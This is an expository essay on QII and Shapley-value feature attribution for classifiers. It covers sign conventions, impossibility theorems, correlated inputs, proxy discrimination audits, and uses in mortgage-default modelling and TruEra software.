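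Since the discussion reverses the equation's sign for both datasets, this looks like a different convention rather than a single slip. The scores fit the discussion better. Gender scores −0.07 for the disparity between men and women in the census data. Under the equation, giving the classifier random genders would widen the gap by seven percentage points, so the classifier would have to be using gender to help women. This would be odd for a classifier trained on data in which men earn more. The chart's layout also supports the discussion's reading, because its axis gives levels of disparity, with a line for the original level, and the scores appear to mark departures from that line.

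The published disparity scores are therefore most likely the gap after randomisation minus the gap before. If so, randomising marital status narrows the gap between men and women by nine points, and randomising relationship widens it by nine. Randomising drug history widens the gap between racial groups by eight points. An agency that relied on the equation would reach the opposite conclusion about all three features.

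Later papers also differ in the order of subtraction. *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering* keeps the order of the 2016 definition, but Sliwinski and colleagues reverse it, which changes every sign in a personal report. The young person with a low income has two scores of −0.125 under the 2016 definition and two scores of +0.25 under theirs. The scores double in size because Sliwinski and colleagues label the classes −1 and 1.

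A reader can tell which convention applies to a set of Shapley scores by adding them up. Under the 2016 definition, the total for someone in class 1 cannot be negative, so a negative total means the analyst subtracted in the opposite order.

### Trends across many people

One signed score does not show a slope, but many together can. If an analyst plots a feature's Shapley scores from a weighted sum against the feature's values, the points lie on a straight line whose slope is the feature's weight. For the housing scheme, the plot rises from −1/3 to 2/3 and falls back to −1/3, which shows that a low-income household needs more income and a high-income household needs less.

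Davila-Pena and colleagues drew plots of this kind for 10,454 people in Galicia, Spain, who had COVID-19 between March and May 2020. Their features were sex, age in four bands and the severity of four types of existing disease. For each value of a feature, they averaged the signed scores of the patients who had the outcome in question. For death, the average score for age was clearly negative among people under 50 and clearly positive among those aged 80 or over. For hospital admission, the average score for being under 50 was −0.184.

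The pattern was different for admission to intensive care, where age had surprisingly little influence overall and the 65 to 79 band stood out rather than the 80 and over band. Davila-Pena and colleagues suggest that many of the oldest patients died in nursing homes before they could reach intensive care. Neither an unsigned score for age nor a single number for the direction of its effect could have shown this pattern.

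Averages in such plots can still hide opposite effects. Suppose a classifier accepts old people with high incomes and young people with low incomes, and that the four combinations of age and income are equally common. The Shapley score for age is 0.25 for everyone it accepts and −0.25 for everyone it refuses. The classifier accepts half of each age group, so the average score is zero for both the old and the young, and a curve of averages would be flat. A plot with one point per person would show two clusters at each age, and colouring the points by income would show that one cluster has high incomes and the other has low incomes.

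These plots are available to a system's operator or to an agency with black-box access. An applicant who receives one personal transparency report has only a single point for each feature, so the report can't show them a trend.

### Monotone influence measures

QII makes no use of the order of a feature's values. If someone swapped the names of the three income levels everywhere in the housing example, the scores would stay the same. The monotone influence measures of Sliwinski and colleagues do use the order. They are the subject of the authors' 2017 paper, whose first version had the title *A Characterization of Monotone Influence Measures for Data Classification*. To compute one, an analyst needs only a list of past cases with their decisions, and no access to the classifier. For a person with record *x* in a dataset *D*,

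$$\phi(x) = \sum_{y \in D,\; y \neq x} (y - x)\;\alpha\big(\lVert y - x \rVert\big)\; s(x,y)$$

Here *s*(*x*, *y*) is 1 if the two records have the same class and −1 if they do not. The weight α depends on the distance between the records, ‖*y* − *x*‖, and the analyst may choose any α that is never negative. The result has one number per feature. It can be pictured as an arrow from the person's record, pointing towards cases with the same decision and away from cases with the other decision. If a refused applicant has a positive number for income, refusals tend to lie at higher incomes and approvals at lower ones, so a lower income is the more promising change.

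Sliwinski and colleagues prove that only measures of this form satisfy six axioms. Adding the same amount to everyone's value of a feature, or swapping the names of the two classes, must not change the result. Rotating or mirroring the data must rotate or mirror the arrow in the same way. The measure must be continuous, and its expected value must be zero if the decisions are purely random. The direction comes from the remaining axiom, monotonicity. Suppose the claim is that Alice was refused a loan because of her old age. Adding an older applicant who was also refused must not weaken the influence of age, and adding an older applicant who got a loan must not strengthen it.

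These measures can distinguish between the two refused households in the housing scheme, but only with a suitable α. The table gives the influence of income when there is one household at each of income levels 1, 2 and 3, and the scheme accepts only the household at level 2.

| Weight α for distance *d* | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1/*d* | 0 | 0 |
| 1/*d*² | −0.5 | 0.5 |

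The last weight, which Sliwinski and colleagues used in their experiment on photographs, gives the right signs. The low-income household's refusal is associated with even lower incomes, so the household should aim for a higher income, and the opposite holds for the high-income household. With a constant weight, the refusal at the other end of the income scale outweighs the nearby acceptance, and both households get the wrong advice. All three weights satisfy the axioms, so the axioms do not guarantee a useful direction. The units also matter, because recording income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars changes which cases count as near.

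The experiment used 12,156 small photographs of happy and sad faces, with the brightness of each pixel as a feature. Shifting one happy face along its arrow seemed to make the person smile more widely. For a tilted face, the result was meaningless, probably because few other faces in the data were tilted. The measure needs many cases similar to the one being explained, and 12,156 pictures is a small sample when each has 2,304 pixels.

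A more serious limitation is that the measure developed by Sliwinski and colleagues can assign influence to an attribute the algorithm never used. They adapted the measure to numerical scores and applied it to 398,684 records from the Chicago Police Department's Strategic Subject List, which scored people from 0 to 500 for their risk of involvement in a shooting. The list's algorithm used eight attributes, and race was not one of them. For an 18-year-old with a score of 346, age had an influence of −66.35, so higher risk scores lay at lower ages, which agrees with an earlier analysis of the list. But race also had an influence, of 38.55, because it is correlated with attributes that the algorithm did use.

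The measure shows direction, but it cannot distinguish features the classifier uses from features that are only correlated with its decisions, which Datta and colleagues designed QII to do. Sliwinski and colleagues acknowledge that only black-box access can establish that race is not an input. Their measure also requires ordered features, so they had to recode race as "same as this person" or "different". It covers two-class classifiers and does not describe the joint effects of several features. When black-box access is available, Sliwinski and colleagues suggest generating more cases close to the person, classifying them and applying the measure to the enlarged dataset. This would address the shortage of similar cases, and if the new cases vary each feature independently, it would also weaken the misleading correlations.

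### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of models, no way of reading Shapley scores can reveal what happens if a person's value for a feature goes up or down a little. The theorems cover every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if a person's scores add up to the model's output for that person minus its average output. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would have if its function were the whole model.

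The Shapley version of QII meets both conditions when the quantity of interest is one person's output. The efficiency axiom makes it complete, since randomising every feature leads to the average output. For linearity, suppose the model is a sum of functions *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …. Randomising feature *i* then changes only the term *fᵢ*, regardless of which other features are already randomised, so the feature's score is *fᵢ*(*xᵢ*) minus the average of *fᵢ*. It gets the same score when *fᵢ* is the whole model. Unary QII is linear but not complete, since both of its scores can be zero for someone whose decision differs from the average.

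The main theorem concerns a reader who sees a person's scores and has to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near that person, for example that its output rises with income or that it falls. Specificity is the probability that the reader recognises the first behaviour, in the worst case over all models that show it, and sensitivity is the same for the second. For any rule that uses only the scores,

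$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

Choosing between the two answers by coin toss gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and always choosing the first gives 1 + 0 = 1. No method of reading the scores guarantees a higher total. A reader therefore cannot reliably tell from the scores whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, or whether a small change would have any effect.

The proof works because a score compares the model's output for one person with its average output over the population, so the score depends partly on how the model treats people far from that person. Changing the model only for those distant people can give the feature any score without affecting what happens nearby. Suppose income is the only feature, there are five equally common income bands, and the classifier refuses an applicant in band 3. Income scores −0.2 whether the classifier accepts only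 band 4, in which case the applicant needs to earn more, or only band 2, in which case the applicant needs to earn less. If it accepts bands 1 and 4, the score is −0.4, even though it treats bands 2 to 4 the same way as when it accepts only band 4.

The theorem assumes that the population includes people outside the immediate neighbourhood, which is nearly always true. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the person with simple bent lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption, but weighted sums do not. Yes-or-no decisions do not satisfy it either, because their outputs can only be 0 and 1, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the charts of Mr X, Mr Y and Mr Z. The example with five bands shows that yes-or-no decisions still have the same ambiguity, and because the example has only one feature,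 the ambiguity also affects unary scores.

A worst case over all possible models may not be typical of real ones. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this with a simple family of models, *f*(*x*) = *axⁿ* − *x*, where *a* is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that, for a person with *x* = 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of cases if the population average of *Xⁿ* is between 1/2 and 1. This result needs a further condition, such as a population average of zero for *X*. With *n* = 2, an average *X* of 0 and an average *X*² of 0.75, the signs differ in 31% of cases. If those averages are instead 0.9 and 0.85, which also satisfy the stated condition, the signs differ in only about 6% of cases.

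Their experiments used five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and examined 20 cases per network. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded whether the output was higher on average when the feature was above its original value or below it. They then tried to predict this from the feature's score. Predictions from KernelSHAP scores were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, KernelSHAP gives the same scores as the Shapley version of QII when both use the same output and population. Methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, such as its slope there, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

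This is good evidence against reading a positive score as "more would be better", but weaker evidence about what a careful reader could infer. The test predicted a rise in the output whenever the score exceeded a certain threshold, regardless of whether the person's value was above or below the average. Kumar and Chandran's formula implies that such a test would do no better than guessing even for a weighted sum, if people are spread evenly around the average. A reader who also knew the person's value could work out the direction perfectly in that case. The experiments do not show how much knowing the value would help with neural networks.

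Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. For models whose output cannot change abruptly, they calculate how many random queries are needed to detect whether small changes to a feature matter. Suppose the output changes by at most as much as the feature does, and the aim is to detect an effect of 1% from changes of up to 5%. By their formula, five queries are enough to find such an effect in a single feature with a probability above 90%. Ten features together require about 20,000 queries, still fewer than the 37,000 samples that Datta and colleagues used for each computation.

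An analyst who computes a unary score for one applicant's income has usually already made the queries needed to find the direction of its effect. The score doesn't show which incomes led to approval, but the analyst can record them. For a refused applicant whose income scores −0.3, that record would show whether those incomes are higher than the applicant's own, lower, or some of each.

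## What is lost when correlations between inputs are broken

QII can distinguish the moving company that hires by lifting ability from the one that hires by gender because it breaks the correlation between the two features. But this produces some records with combinations of features that people rarely have, and the classifier's decisions about those records may be arbitrary. The score also leaves out any effect a feature has through other features, because those stay the same.

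### Unlikely and impossible people

The *adult* census data record both people's gender and whether they are husbands or wives, so randomising gender produces female husbands and male wives. Randomising one of the two education fields produces people with a doctorate according to one field and only preschool according to the other. Training selects for a classifier that makes few mistakes on the training records. Those records contain almost no such people, so they barely constrain how the classifier treats such people.

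Sen and colleagues call this problem "covariate shift in causal testing". In their example, a lender's data contain young people with low incomes and older people with high incomes. One classifier uses only income, another uses only age, and a third combines the two. All three make nearly the same decisions about real applicants. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the applicants are old with a high income and the other half are young with a low income.

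| Rule for acceptance | Average QII of age | Average QII of income |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 0 | 0.5 |
| Old | 0.5 | 0 |
| Old with a high income | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The three rules make the same decision about any given applicant. They differ only for old people with low incomes and young people with high incomes, who make up half of the records once the analyst randomises age. If a lender retrained its classifier, the Average QII of age could therefore rise from 0 to 0.5 even if every applicant got the same decision as before.

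The scores in the table are still correct. The second rule does use age, and it would accept an old applicant with a low income if one ever applied. Whether a rule uses age can matter in law, because Sen and colleagues note that a lender may be able to justify using income, even if this favours one age group, but not using age itself. The scores don't support conclusions about the data, or about other classifiers trained on them. An arbitrary choice between correlated inputs may also explain why Mr Y's preschool education counted heavily against him as a number but not as a category. The two fields always agree in real records, so the training algorithm could have fitted those records about equally well using either one.

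Sen and colleagues prove two theorems about the problem. For the first, let φ be a condition that picks out unusual records, such as "old with a low income or young with a high income". Suppose that

$$P\big(\varphi(X)\big) \leq \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad P\big(\varphi(X_{-i}U_i) \wedge \neg\varphi(X)\big) = \gamma$$

In words, at most a share ε of real records are unusual, and randomising feature *i* turns an ordinary record into an unusual one with probability γ. Then for any classifier *c* there are classifiers *c*₁ and *c*₂, each of which disagrees with *c* on at most a share ε of real records, such that

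$$\iota_{\text{avg}}(i; c_1) \geq \frac{\gamma}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \iota_{\text{avg}}(i; c_2) \leq 1 - \frac{\gamma}{2}$$

The proof uses a classifier that makes the same decisions as *c* on ordinary records, with its decision on each kind of unusual record set by a coin toss. When randomisation turns an ordinary record into an unusual one, the decision changes with probability 1/2. The influence, averaged over all outcomes of the tosses, lies between γ/2 and 1 − γ/2, so each inequality holds for at least one outcome.

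The theorem alone does not prove that two classifiers with similar decisions have different influences, because γ/2 is never more than 1 − γ/2 and a single classifier can satisfy both inequalities. It does show that a score below γ/2 could have been γ/2 or higher, and that a score above 1 − γ/2 could have been 1 − γ/2 or lower, with hardly any change in real decisions. In the example, ε is 0 and γ is 0.5, so the theorem guarantees one classifier with an influence of at least 0.25 for age and one with at most 0.75. The classifiers in the table do differ, with scores from 0 to 0.5.

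The second theorem gives a condition under which influences must be close. If two classifiers *c* and *c′* disagree on at most a share ε₁ of the real records and a share ε₂ of the altered ones, then

$$\big|\iota_{\text{avg}}(i; c) - \iota_{\text{avg}}(i; c')\big| \leq \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$$

A pair consisting of an original record and its altered copy can count towards one classifier's score and not the other's only if the classifiers disagree about at least one of the two records. The income rule and the age rule agree on every real applicant, but they disagree on half of the records after the analyst randomises age. Their scores for age can therefore differ by at most 0.5, and the actual difference is 0.5.

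### Training on altered records

The second theorem suggests fixing this by also training the classifier on altered records. Sen and colleagues call their version counterfactual active learning. After training a classifier, the analyst computes the Average QII of every feature, and an expert picks one whose influence looks suspicious. The algorithm draws a batch of records with that feature randomised, and someone labels each with the correct class. The analyst then adds these records to the training data, trains a new classifier and repeats the process.

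To test this, Sen and colleagues trained one model on a full dataset and treated it as the truth. They then removed every record that met a randomly chosen condition and trained a second model on part of the rest, so that the two models had different influences. The first model labelled 200 altered records in each of 20 rounds. The researchers averaged the results over 50 runs and used three datasets: *adult*, *arrests* and a set of Lending Club loans with 19 financial variables.

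With logistic regression, the second model's influences moved close to the first's on all three datasets. They moved fastest when the algorithm always chose the feature with the largest remaining difference, except on *arrests*. Choosing at random worked about as well there, probably because the dataset has only six features. Labelling more real records from the reduced dataset instead hardly changed the influences. After the extra training, the second model was no less accurate on the reduced dataset and made fewer errors on the full one. Decision trees and random forests showed a similar trend in their influences.

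The experiment shows that one model can learn another's influences, but the model used as the truth was itself trained only on real records. Its decisions about unusual people were therefore no better founded than anyone else's. To get a true label, a lender would need to find out whether an applicant who does not exist would have repaid a loan. Sen and colleagues assume that all labels are equally certain and equally easy to obtain, but acknowledge that labeling records far from the real data might require actual experiments.

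### Influence through other features

When a classifier does not receive a protected attribute, every version of QII gives that attribute a score of zero. The attribute may still shape the decisions. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, show how leaving out race can move its effect to another feature. In their example, loan officers have set interest rates by the formula

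$$\text{rate} = \text{base} - \text{salary} - \text{race}$$

where race has a positive code for white applicants and a negative one for everyone else. The officers ignored ZIP codes, but a score for the wealth of an applicant's neighbourhood has a correlation of *r* with race. A model that learns from these decisions without seeing race arrives at

$$\text{rate} = \text{base} - \text{salary} - r \times \text{ZIP code score}$$

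Suppose the race codes are 1 and −1, both groups are equally large and have the same average salary, the ZIP code score has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and *r* is 0.6. The officers charged non-white applicants 2 percentage points more. The model charges them 0.72 points more on average, although race has no influence on the model by any QII measure. The scores would correctly show that the model uses ZIP codes, but not that it uses them in place of race.

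Grabowicz and colleagues propose removing the influence of race while keeping the influence of every other feature at the level it had when race was included. Here, that leaves only the base rate and salary. Influence scores are useful for this because comparing the models with and without race would show the weight on ZIP codes rising from zero.

Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, developed an audit for such cases. They distinguish direct influence, which works through the feature itself, from indirect influence, which works through related features. To measure both kinds for gender, the audit changes the other features just enough that nobody could predict gender from them, then runs the classifier again without retraining it. For a numerical feature, people keep their rank within their own group. For example, a woman who can lift more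 weight than 70% of the women is given a value halfway between her own and that of a man who can lift more weight than 70% of the men. The influence of gender is the resulting fall in accuracy, or in agreement with the classifier's original decisions.

At the moving company that hires by lifting ability alone, 60% of the men and 20% of the women can lift the weight. The audit would bring both groups to 40%, which changes the decision for a fifth of each group. Agreement would fall from 100% to 80%, so gender would have an influence of 0.2, compared with an Average QII of zero. The influence of 0.2 shows that information about gender reaches the decisions, but not how. QII on group disparity identifies lifting ability as the route, with a score of 0.4, and the company would need that information for a defence of business necessity.

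Adler and colleagues tested the audit on 6,000 artificial records in which feature B was twice feature A, and feature C was minus A. Their decision tree used only A. A direct method by Henelius and colleagues, which shuffles features, found no influence for B or C, and Average QII would find none either. In the audit, removing information about B or C reduced agreement to 53%, and removing information about A reduced it to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The audit therefore scores an exact copy of a feature the classifier uses almost as high as the feature itself, even if the copy played no part in the decisions.

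They also compared the two methods on a decision tree for the *adult* data. In the table, lower agreement means more influence. The last column measures how well the other features predict the one in question, where 1 is perfect.

| Feature | Agreement after shuffling | Agreement after the audit | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 100% | 87% | 0.62 |
| Race | 100% | 92% | 0.25 |
| Relationship | 99% | 84% | 0.69 |
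| Marital status | 87% | 82% | 0.74 |
| Education (category) | 98% | 65% | 1.00 |
| Education (number) | 92% | 65% | 1.00 |
| Capital gain | 94% | 56% | 0.16 |

The tree made no measurable direct use of gender, but auditing gender changed 13% of its decisions. The two education fields, which contain the same information, get the same score. The result for capital gain is harder to explain, because the other features predict it poorly and yet the audit found far more influence than shuffling did. Part of that influence may come from the procedure distorting the other columns. Adler and colleagues also acknowledge that the procedure cannot guarantee removing all the information about the audited feature, because it treats each column separately.

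Adler and colleagues criticise the published QII ranking for the census data because marital status and relationship, both proxies for gender, rank first and third while gender ranks ninth. They argue that the ranking misses the influence these features share. They are right, but Average QII is meant to separate a feature's own effect from that of its correlates. The fairer comparison is with QII on group disparity, which Datta and colleagues offer for finding proxies.

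That measure can also miss proxies when several carry the same information. Suppose three fields each reveal an applicant's gender perfectly, and a classifier accepts anyone for whom at least two of the fields have the male value, so it accepts every man and no women. Randomising any one field changes no decisions, so all three fields score zero for disparity, and so does gender. Randomising any two together closes the gap, because both replacement values come from the same person, so they match and decide the outcome. Each pair scores 1, as does the set of all three, and the Shapley value would divide that total equally among the fields.

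### Proxies inside a classifier

A disparity measure does not reveal discrimination if the classifier's operator has hidden the disparity. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson et al., 2017) describes a bank that uses ZIP codes to favour white applicants but masks this by also offering loans to people who are unlikely to want one. Suppose the bank makes offers only to interested people in white areas and uninterested people in black areas. If half of each group is interested, half of each group receives an offer, so group disparity is zero. It stays at zero when the analyst randomises ZIP codes or interest. The Average QII of the ZIP code is high, but it would also be high for a bank that selected ZIP codes for reasons unrelated to race.

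To detect such cases, the 2017 method looks for proxies among a classifier's intermediate results, such as the answer to "Is this ZIP code in a white area?" A classifier has proxy use if one of these results meets two conditions. It must have a strong association with the protected attribute, and it must influence the final decision. The strength of the association between an intermediate result *V* and the attribute *Z* is

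$$d(V,Z) = 1 - \frac{H(V\mid Z) + H(Z\mid V)}{H(V,Z)}$$

*H* stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so *d* is 1 if each of the two determines the other and 0 if they are independent. The association has to hold in both directions, so a bank that picks some white and some black areas is not at fault just because ZIP codes predict race. For the second condition, the method applies Average QII to the intermediate result, replacing it with the result for another person chosen at random. The analyst sets a threshold for each quantity, and a human decides whether any proxy use found is acceptable.

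Datta and colleagues tried this on a decision tree that predicts income from the *adult* data without using gender, treating a high predicted income as approval for a loan. The first test in the tree was on relationship, which was strongly associated with gender and had a high influence. Their repair algorithm replaces parts of a classifier with constants, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy the least. It kept the relationship test but replaced a test of education further down one branch, which greatly reduced relationship's influence on the decision.

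The method requires access to the classifier's code, which QII does not. A theorem in the same paper explains why black-box access is not enough. It concerns four requirements for any definition of proxy use:

- Using the protected attribute itself counts as proxy use.
- Computing the attribute from other inputs, instead of receiving it, makes no difference.
- Adding an input that the classifier ignores makes no difference.
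- There is no proxy use if the inputs are independent of the attribute.

No definition that depends only on which outputs follow from which inputs can meet all four. For example, suppose applicants answer two independent yes-or-no questions, half of them say yes to each, and the protected attribute is whether the two answers match. One classifier works out the second answer from the first answer and the protected attribute, then bases its decision on the second answer. Another reads the second answer directly and decides the same way. The two classifiers make identical decisions, but the first uses the protected attribute and the second uses an input that is independent of it.

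The 2017 definition avoids the conflict by depending on how the program is written. An operator could exploit this dependence to evade the definition, so the method assumes a cooperative operator. It can miss a proxy made of many small pieces spread through the code. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) apply the same definition to privacy in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*. One example is a shop that does not know which customers are pregnant but chooses advertisements based on purchases that reveal it.

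### Independent or conditional replacement

An analyst could avoid creating impossible people by drawing replacement values only from people who resemble the person in the remaining features, as in Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP. But this gives credit to features that the classifier never uses, such as lifting ability at the company that hires all men.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that this is a mistake about causation. They distinguish a person's actual characteristics from the values that someone enters into the algorithm. Characteristics may affect one another in complicated ways, but only the entered values cause the output. To find the effect of fixing some of these values, the analyst should let the others vary as they do in the population as a whole:

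$$E\big[Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)\big] = E\big[f(x_T, X_{\bar{T}})\big]$$

*Y* is the output of the model *f*, *T* is the set of features held at the person's own values, *T̄* contains the rest, and *do* marks an intervention rather than an observation. The features in *T̄* stay correlated with each other but not with *T*, as in set QII. Janzing and colleagues write that the 2016 QII paper already contained all of their ideas, at least implicitly. They oppose efforts to "improve" SHAP software by estimating the conditional version more accurately, because they regard the usual approximation as the right quantity.

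Their experiments add little to this argument. They used linear models and defined a feature's true contribution as its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average. Independent replacement came closer to this than conditional replacement did, but for a linear model, independent replacement computes exactly that contribution, so the definition guaranteed the result.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found a practical problem with conditional replacement. If nobody else in the data shares any of a person's values, whichever feature the analyst fixes first accounts for that person's entire difference from the average. All the features then get equal Shapley scores, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features,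 but the conditional method also gave scores to the other seven. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would have made all ten scores identical. Treating similar values as equal reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on how similar the values have to be.

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to compare a person with a single reference record. For a refused loan applicant, the analyst can choose a reference of the same age, so that age scores zero and only features the applicant can change receive credit. Like Merrick and Taly, they describe QII as drawing each feature separately, whereas the 2016 paper defines it with joint draws. Suppose a classifier accepts only people who have both of two characteristics, and that half of the population has both and the other half has neither. An accepted person's Shapley scores add up to 0.5 with joint draws but 0.75 with separate draws.

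The dispute is easier to settle when the purpose of the score is clear. Independent replacement measures how the classifier's decision would change if a field had a different value, while conditional replacement measures how much knowing the field's value changes the decision one would expect. For an old person with a high income, the conditional Shapley scores are 0.25 for age and 0.25 for income under all three lending rules, because each real applicant gets the same decision under every rule. With independent replacement, age scores 0 and income 0.5 under the income rule, age scores 0.5 and income 0 under the age rule, and each scores 0.25 under the combined rule.

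An agency that wants to know whether a lender uses age in its decisions therefore needs independent replacement. Conditional scores are useful for learning what a decision reveals about a person, or whether race is associated with the decisions of a classifier that never receives it. They cannot show whether such an association comes from redlining or from a feature the lender may legitimately use.

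### A simulation with correlated data

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, Cickovic and Serafino measured how much correlation affects four popular methods: SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance. (A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature.) They generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and mostly weakly correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

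They trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network on each dataset and ranked the features with each method. They compared these rankings with the order of the weights used to generate the data, using a coefficient that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Over 500 runs, agreement was close to 1 with independent features. With correlated features, median agreement was between 0.3 and 0.8 for most combinations of model and method, and some runs had negative values. In many runs, one of the three most important features fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

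Cickovic and Serafino did not test QII. But permutation importance uses the same randomised intervention, and common SHAP software also replaces features independently, so QII rankings would probably have differed from the generating weights too.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the scores should describe. The generating weights describe how the data were generated, while these methods describe a fitted model, which may have learned something else. Suppose income alone determines who repays, and age is almost perfectly correlated with income. Training could then produce a classifier that relies on age and is almost as accurate as one that relies on income. A method that ranked age first would describe that classifier correctly but score lower in this comparison.

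The simulation is therefore good evidence against using feature rankings to learn what drives an outcome in the world. It is weaker evidence for the post's claim that the methods obscure what drives a model's behaviour, because low agreement can come from the method, the model or both. A comparison with the fitted models could have separated these causes, most easily for the linear regression, whose weights can be read directly.

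Cickovic and Serafino consider the conditional version of SHAP too computationally demanding and fragile for routine use with many features. They suggest sorting correlated features into groups, such as credit behaviour or demographics, and reporting one score for each group. Set QII can produce such scores. If the analyst randomises age and income together in the lending example, every altered record describes a kind of person who exists, and the average influence of the pair is 0.5 under all three rules. But the pair's score doesn't show whether the lender relies on age or on income.

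## How the scores have been used and understood

The Bank of England published a test of QII on real loans almost seven years before Cickovic and Serafino's simulation. *Machine learning explainability in finance* (Bracke, Datta and colleagues, 2019) used QII to explain a machine-learning model that predicts mortgage defaults. Two of its four authors, Datta and Sen, had also written the 2016 paper. The other two, Jung and Bracke (2019), explained the work to a wider audience in a post on the Bank's staff blog.

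### Predicting mortgage defaults

The researchers trained the model on data from 6 million UK mortgages. They then treated it as a black box, intervening on its inputs to estimate each input's Shapley value. The loans were real, but the researchers had built the model themselves, as in the 2016 paper. Jung and Bracke distinguish five types of explanation because a borrower, a bank manager and a regulator want to know different things.

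| Type | Question | Answer in the mortgage study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Why did the model make this prediction for this borrower? | The borrower's own influence scores |
| 2 | What drives the predictions in general? | Averages over thousands of borrowers' scores |
| 3 | How does the model differ from a simpler one? | The same averages for both models |
| 4 | How does the prediction vary with a feature? | A plot with one point per borrower |
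| 5 | How will the model behave on new kinds of data? | Simulations |

Bracke and colleagues found that the age of the mortgage was the top driver of predicted default, both in a machine-learning model and in a simple linear one. Other main drivers included the current interest rate and the ratio of the loan to the property's value. The main drivers were mostly the same in both models, but the importance of the interest rate differed. Bracke and colleagues note that these results are in line with earlier research in economics and finance. That makes the model more plausible, but it is a weak test of QII, since a faulty measure can also rank familiar features highest.

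A ranking of inputs by their average influence across a population can't show the direction of that influence. Positive and negative scores largely cancel out, so the average is informative only if it uses their absolute values.

Jung and Bracke used the type 4 plots to show the direction of the interest rate's influence. They plot each borrower's rate against its influence on the predicted risk. The points form a straight line for the linear model and what Jung and Bracke call a "slightly muddled up-and-down of dots" for the machine-learning model. Two borrowers who pay the same rate can have different influence scores for that rate, because its effect depends on the rest of the borrower's record. The scatter therefore reflects how the model works, and a single plus or minus sign for the interest rate would have hidden it.

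The ranking measures influence in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of no default. On this scale, a score of 0.69 doubles the odds, which raises a risk of 1% to about 2%. The baseline is the average log-odds, which is less intuitive than the average risk. If half of all borrowers have a predicted risk of 1% and the other half 9%, the average risk is 5%, but the average log-odds correspond to a risk of 3.1%. A new borrower with a risk of 4% would have scores that add up to a positive number, which suggests a high risk even though 4% is below the average.

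Bracke and colleagues found that explanations varied significantly between groups of loans because the model was not linear. They added clustering, which automatically sorts similar cases into groups, so that they could explain different kinds of loan separately. The earlier example of age and income shows why one average may not be enough. The average size of age's Shapley score is 0.25 over all four kinds of people, but 0.375 among those with high incomes and 0.125 among those with low incomes.

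The researchers also ran simulations on data that had not been used to train or test the model, and concluded that "notable model uncertainties" remain. Jung and Bracke give the example of an interest rate of 10%, which lies outside their plot. One can extend the linear model's line to that rate, but the machine-learning model has no such line, so only a test can show what it predicts for such a loan. The same uncertainty affects the QII scores, since replacing features independently creates loans with combinations of features that were rare in the model's training data.

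### The claim that QII cannot explain one customer's result

Zoldi, the chief analytics officer of the credit-scoring company FICO, criticised the mortgage study in the trade magazine *Retail Banker International*. Zoldi said that QII describes only a model's overall behaviour and cannot explain an individual customer's result, which would make it unsuitable under European data protection law.

Average QII describes a whole population, but QII can also explain a single record, as the charts of Mr X, Mr Y and Mr Z do. The mortgage study by Bracke and colleagues also starts from individual borrowers, then averages their scores to get its general ranking. Zoldi treats QII and Shapley values as separate techniques and finds it unclear how the study used Shapley values, but Bracke and colleagues state that they used QII's interventions to estimate them.

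Two of Zoldi's other objections are stronger. QII does query the model about combinations of values that nobody has observed. A single score also does not reveal a non-linear relationship, although many scores together can, as the plot of interest rates shows. Zoldi instead recommends FICO's own approach, which uses neural networks with so few connections that people can inspect the learned relationships.

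### TruEra and Snowflake

Datta and Sen founded the company TruEra with Will Uppington in about 2019 to sell software for testing and monitoring machine-learning models. TruEra has named the banks Standard Chartered and KBC and the insurer Zurich among its customers, so the founders' work reached the kind of firm the 2016 paper was concerned with. The customer list does not show which of these firms used QII scores, or whether any applicant ever saw one.

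The term has a narrower meaning in TruEra's documentation than in the 2016 paper. *Understanding Quantitative Input Influence (QII)* defines QII values as "unbiased estimates of Shapley values" for a model's decision on one case. "Unbiased" here means that the sampling errors average out over many repetitions, not that the model doesn't discriminate. In the documentation's example, a model has rejected Jane's loan application. Her QII values show how much her income contributed to the rejection, and averages over many applicants might show that debt matters most overall.

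TruEra illustrates the baseline with a model that returns 42 for every input. All the model's QII values are zero because every prediction equals the average.

TruEra states one property too strongly when it says that two features receive equal values if the model treats them identically. The moving company that hires only men who can lift a certain weight is a counterexample, because its rule treats gender and lifting ability identically but their scores are 0.05 and 0.45. TruEra also writes that QII values "carefully account for correlated inputs", although QII breaks the correlations.

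Another listed property does concern direction. If a change to a feature raises the prediction whatever the other features are, the feature's score must rise too. This is correct, but it compares two scores for the same person, before and after the change, and Jane has only the score from before.

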